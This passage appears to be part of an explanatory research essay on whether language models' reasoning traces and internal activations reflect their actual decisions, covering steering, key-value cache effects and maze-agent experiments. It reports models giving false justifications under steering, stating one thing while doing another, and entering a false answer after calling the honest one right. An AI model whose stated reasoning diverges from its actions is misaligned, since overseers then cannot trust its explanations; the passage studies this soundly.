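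To test whether the direction influences the answer, they added multiples of it to the activations at every token after the prompt, a technique called steering. This often reversed the answer. Random directions of the same size also reversed some answers, but fewer. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it changed its answer and justified the new one by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model reasoned from true premises to a conclusion that did not follow from them.

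This steering experiment can't show that the model's lean before the trace caused the answer, because Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the answer itself. Part of the effect may therefore be a direct push toward one answer at the end. They point out that stopping the steering just before the answer would separate that push from any earlier effect. When they repeated the experiment on a model trained to reason, they could still predict the answer to some extent, but steering rarely changed it.

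Okcu and colleagues also had little success with steering. They could predict fairly well how decided GPT-OSS-20B was from the activations for the last 12 tokens of a partial trace. Yet adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens with those from another trace produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. These results show that a signal that predicts a decision does not necessarily control it. The activations may still matter, because the edits covered only a small part of the information available to the model.

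### How an early lean and an effective trace can coexist

Two further tests by Cox and colleagues seem to conflict. When they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests the models did not need the trace. But when they replaced it with a trace supporting the opposite answer, more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms changed, even though reasoning generally added little accuracy on that task.

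Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that the question alone gives a gap of 2, and any trace that supports one side moves the gap by 6 toward that side.

| What precedes the answer | Calculation | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A trace that argues for Yes | 2 + 6 | 8 | Yes |
| A trace that argues for No | 2 − 6 | −4 | No |

The model still answers Yes without the trace, but it answers No when the trace is replaced with one that argues for No. Its early lean decides the answer when it has no argument to read, but an argument has a larger effect than the lean. Removing the trace tests whether the model would have given the same answer anyway, and replacing it tests whether the text can change the answer.

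The lean can also affect the answer through the trace. A model that leans toward Yes is more likely to write an argument for Yes, which then raises the gap. In that case, the activations before the trace predict the answer well, even though the gap at the answer position depends mostly on the text. Steering would change both the argument and the answer, as in the Messi example.

An experimenter who samples many traces for one question already has some of the evidence needed to separate these effects. The question is the same in every run, so the activations before the trace are the same too. If 26 of 40 traces end in Yes and 14 in No, the early lean can't explain why one trace ended in Yes and another in No, so the difference must come from the sampled text. If all 40 end in Yes, the experimenter has no such variation to learn from and has to insert a trace that argues for No.

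If the gap is −1.5 before reasoning and strongly positive after most traces, the reasoning has changed the answer. If the gap is positive both before and after, the trace may have made Yes more likely or may have had no important effect. Near-certainty after the trace does not distinguish these two cases, because saturation makes them look alike.

### The same words with a different cache

All of these tests assume that the text is the only information available to the model at the answer position. This assumption normally holds, but it can fail because of how models store their earlier computations.

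When a model processes a token, each layer computes two vectors for it, a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information from it. The software keeps these vectors in a key-value cache so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. In ordinary use, the text determines the cache, so running a stored trace through the model again gives the same gap, apart from rounding.

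Steering breaks this link because altering the activations while the model writes leaves traces in the cache that remain after the steering ends. Running the same words through the model without steering produces a cache without those traces. The model then retrieves different information from the same words, so the two gaps can differ.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this to separate the effect of words from the effect of stored state. A model wrote six short descriptions of its experience in each of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While the model processed and wrote about one of the zones, they steered it along a direction computed from passages about positive states, such as contentment, and negative ones, such as dread. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue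 in. Their choice margin was the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name, which has the same form as a Yes/No gap.

More positive steering still gave the steered zone a larger margin when the cache was rebuilt from the text alone, because the steering had made the descriptions more positive. The effect was generally larger with the original cache. The difference between the two margins measures how much the stored state adds to the effect of the text.

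The stored state might have mattered only in combination with text written under steering. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second experiment in which the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. They applied the steering only while rebuilding the cache, and only to the passages about one zone. The text was the same in every condition, and the margin still rose with the steering. The effect was robust in five of seven open-weight models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. In OLMo-2-32B, the model they studied most closely, random directions of the same size had much smaller effects that averaged close to zero.

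When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect changed sign in every model that had shown one. A general pull toward the steered zone's name would have raised its probability under both questions, so the sign change is good evidence that the stored state affected how the model rated the zone. The rating does not seem to depend on whose experience the text describes. In the three models they tested, steering the passages had almost the same effect when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya. Berg and Kaiser take no position on whether the models experience anything.

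The descriptions of the zones were not reasoning traces, and nobody steers a model in a normal evaluation. Running the stored trace through the model again is therefore enough for a standard Yes/No measurement. But if an experimenter steers the model while it reasons, the written trace no longer contains everything that affects the answer. The study should then report the gap both with the original cache and after re-reading, and attribute only the re-read gap to the words in the trace.

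### Stated decision, internal signal and action

Okcu and colleagues directly compared what a model says with what it does. In three cases where GPT-OSS-20B tried to walk into a wall, they asked it separately whether the cell in that direction was blocked, and it correctly answered that it was each time. They picked these cases because the model had failed, so they don't show how common the problem is. A separate question may also bring out information that the model did not use when it chose the move.

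A larger sample supports the same conclusion. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked the model six factual questions about the maze while it reasoned, such as whether it held the key. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. The preferred move went from good to bad 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct. A Yes/No gap for "Is the way blocked?" would not have shown most of these changes in the preferred move.

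The forced choice of a move did much better. At the last reading in each trace, it matched the move the model then made in all 1,276 decisions. In that reading, the options were the actions themselves, and the model was in the middle of choosing one. A readout of an action in its own context therefore predicts that action well, while a readout of a related statement can fail to predict it even when the statement is true. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral judgment, a model likewise called the honest waiting time right and then usually entered a false one.

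A model's statements about itself can also differ from its actions. In another experiment by Berg and Kaiser, OLMo-2-32B could call a tool that removed the steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. In one of these turns, it wrote that, as an AI, it has no personal experiences and can't say how things are going for it, but it still called the tool.

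Reading the decision from the activations instead of the words also requires interpretation. In the maze, classifiers trained on activations from before the reasoning correctly identified whether the agent held the key in 100.0% of new positions, compared with 89.5% for classifiers trained on activations from the end of the reasoning. Over the same interval, the model's moves became more consistent with the beliefs and preferences that Okcu and colleagues had inferred for it. Its behaviour thus became more consistent while this information became harder to read from its activations, and the activations were no closer to being the "real" decision than the words were.

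A gap of 9.5 on the nuclear-plant question therefore supports the claim that the model would answer Yes given this question, trace and cue. The gap does not measure whether the model privately believes that rerouting is right. Testing the prediction that the agent would reroute the power would require putting the model in charge of a simulated plant, letting it reason there, and reading the probabilities of the commands it can issue.
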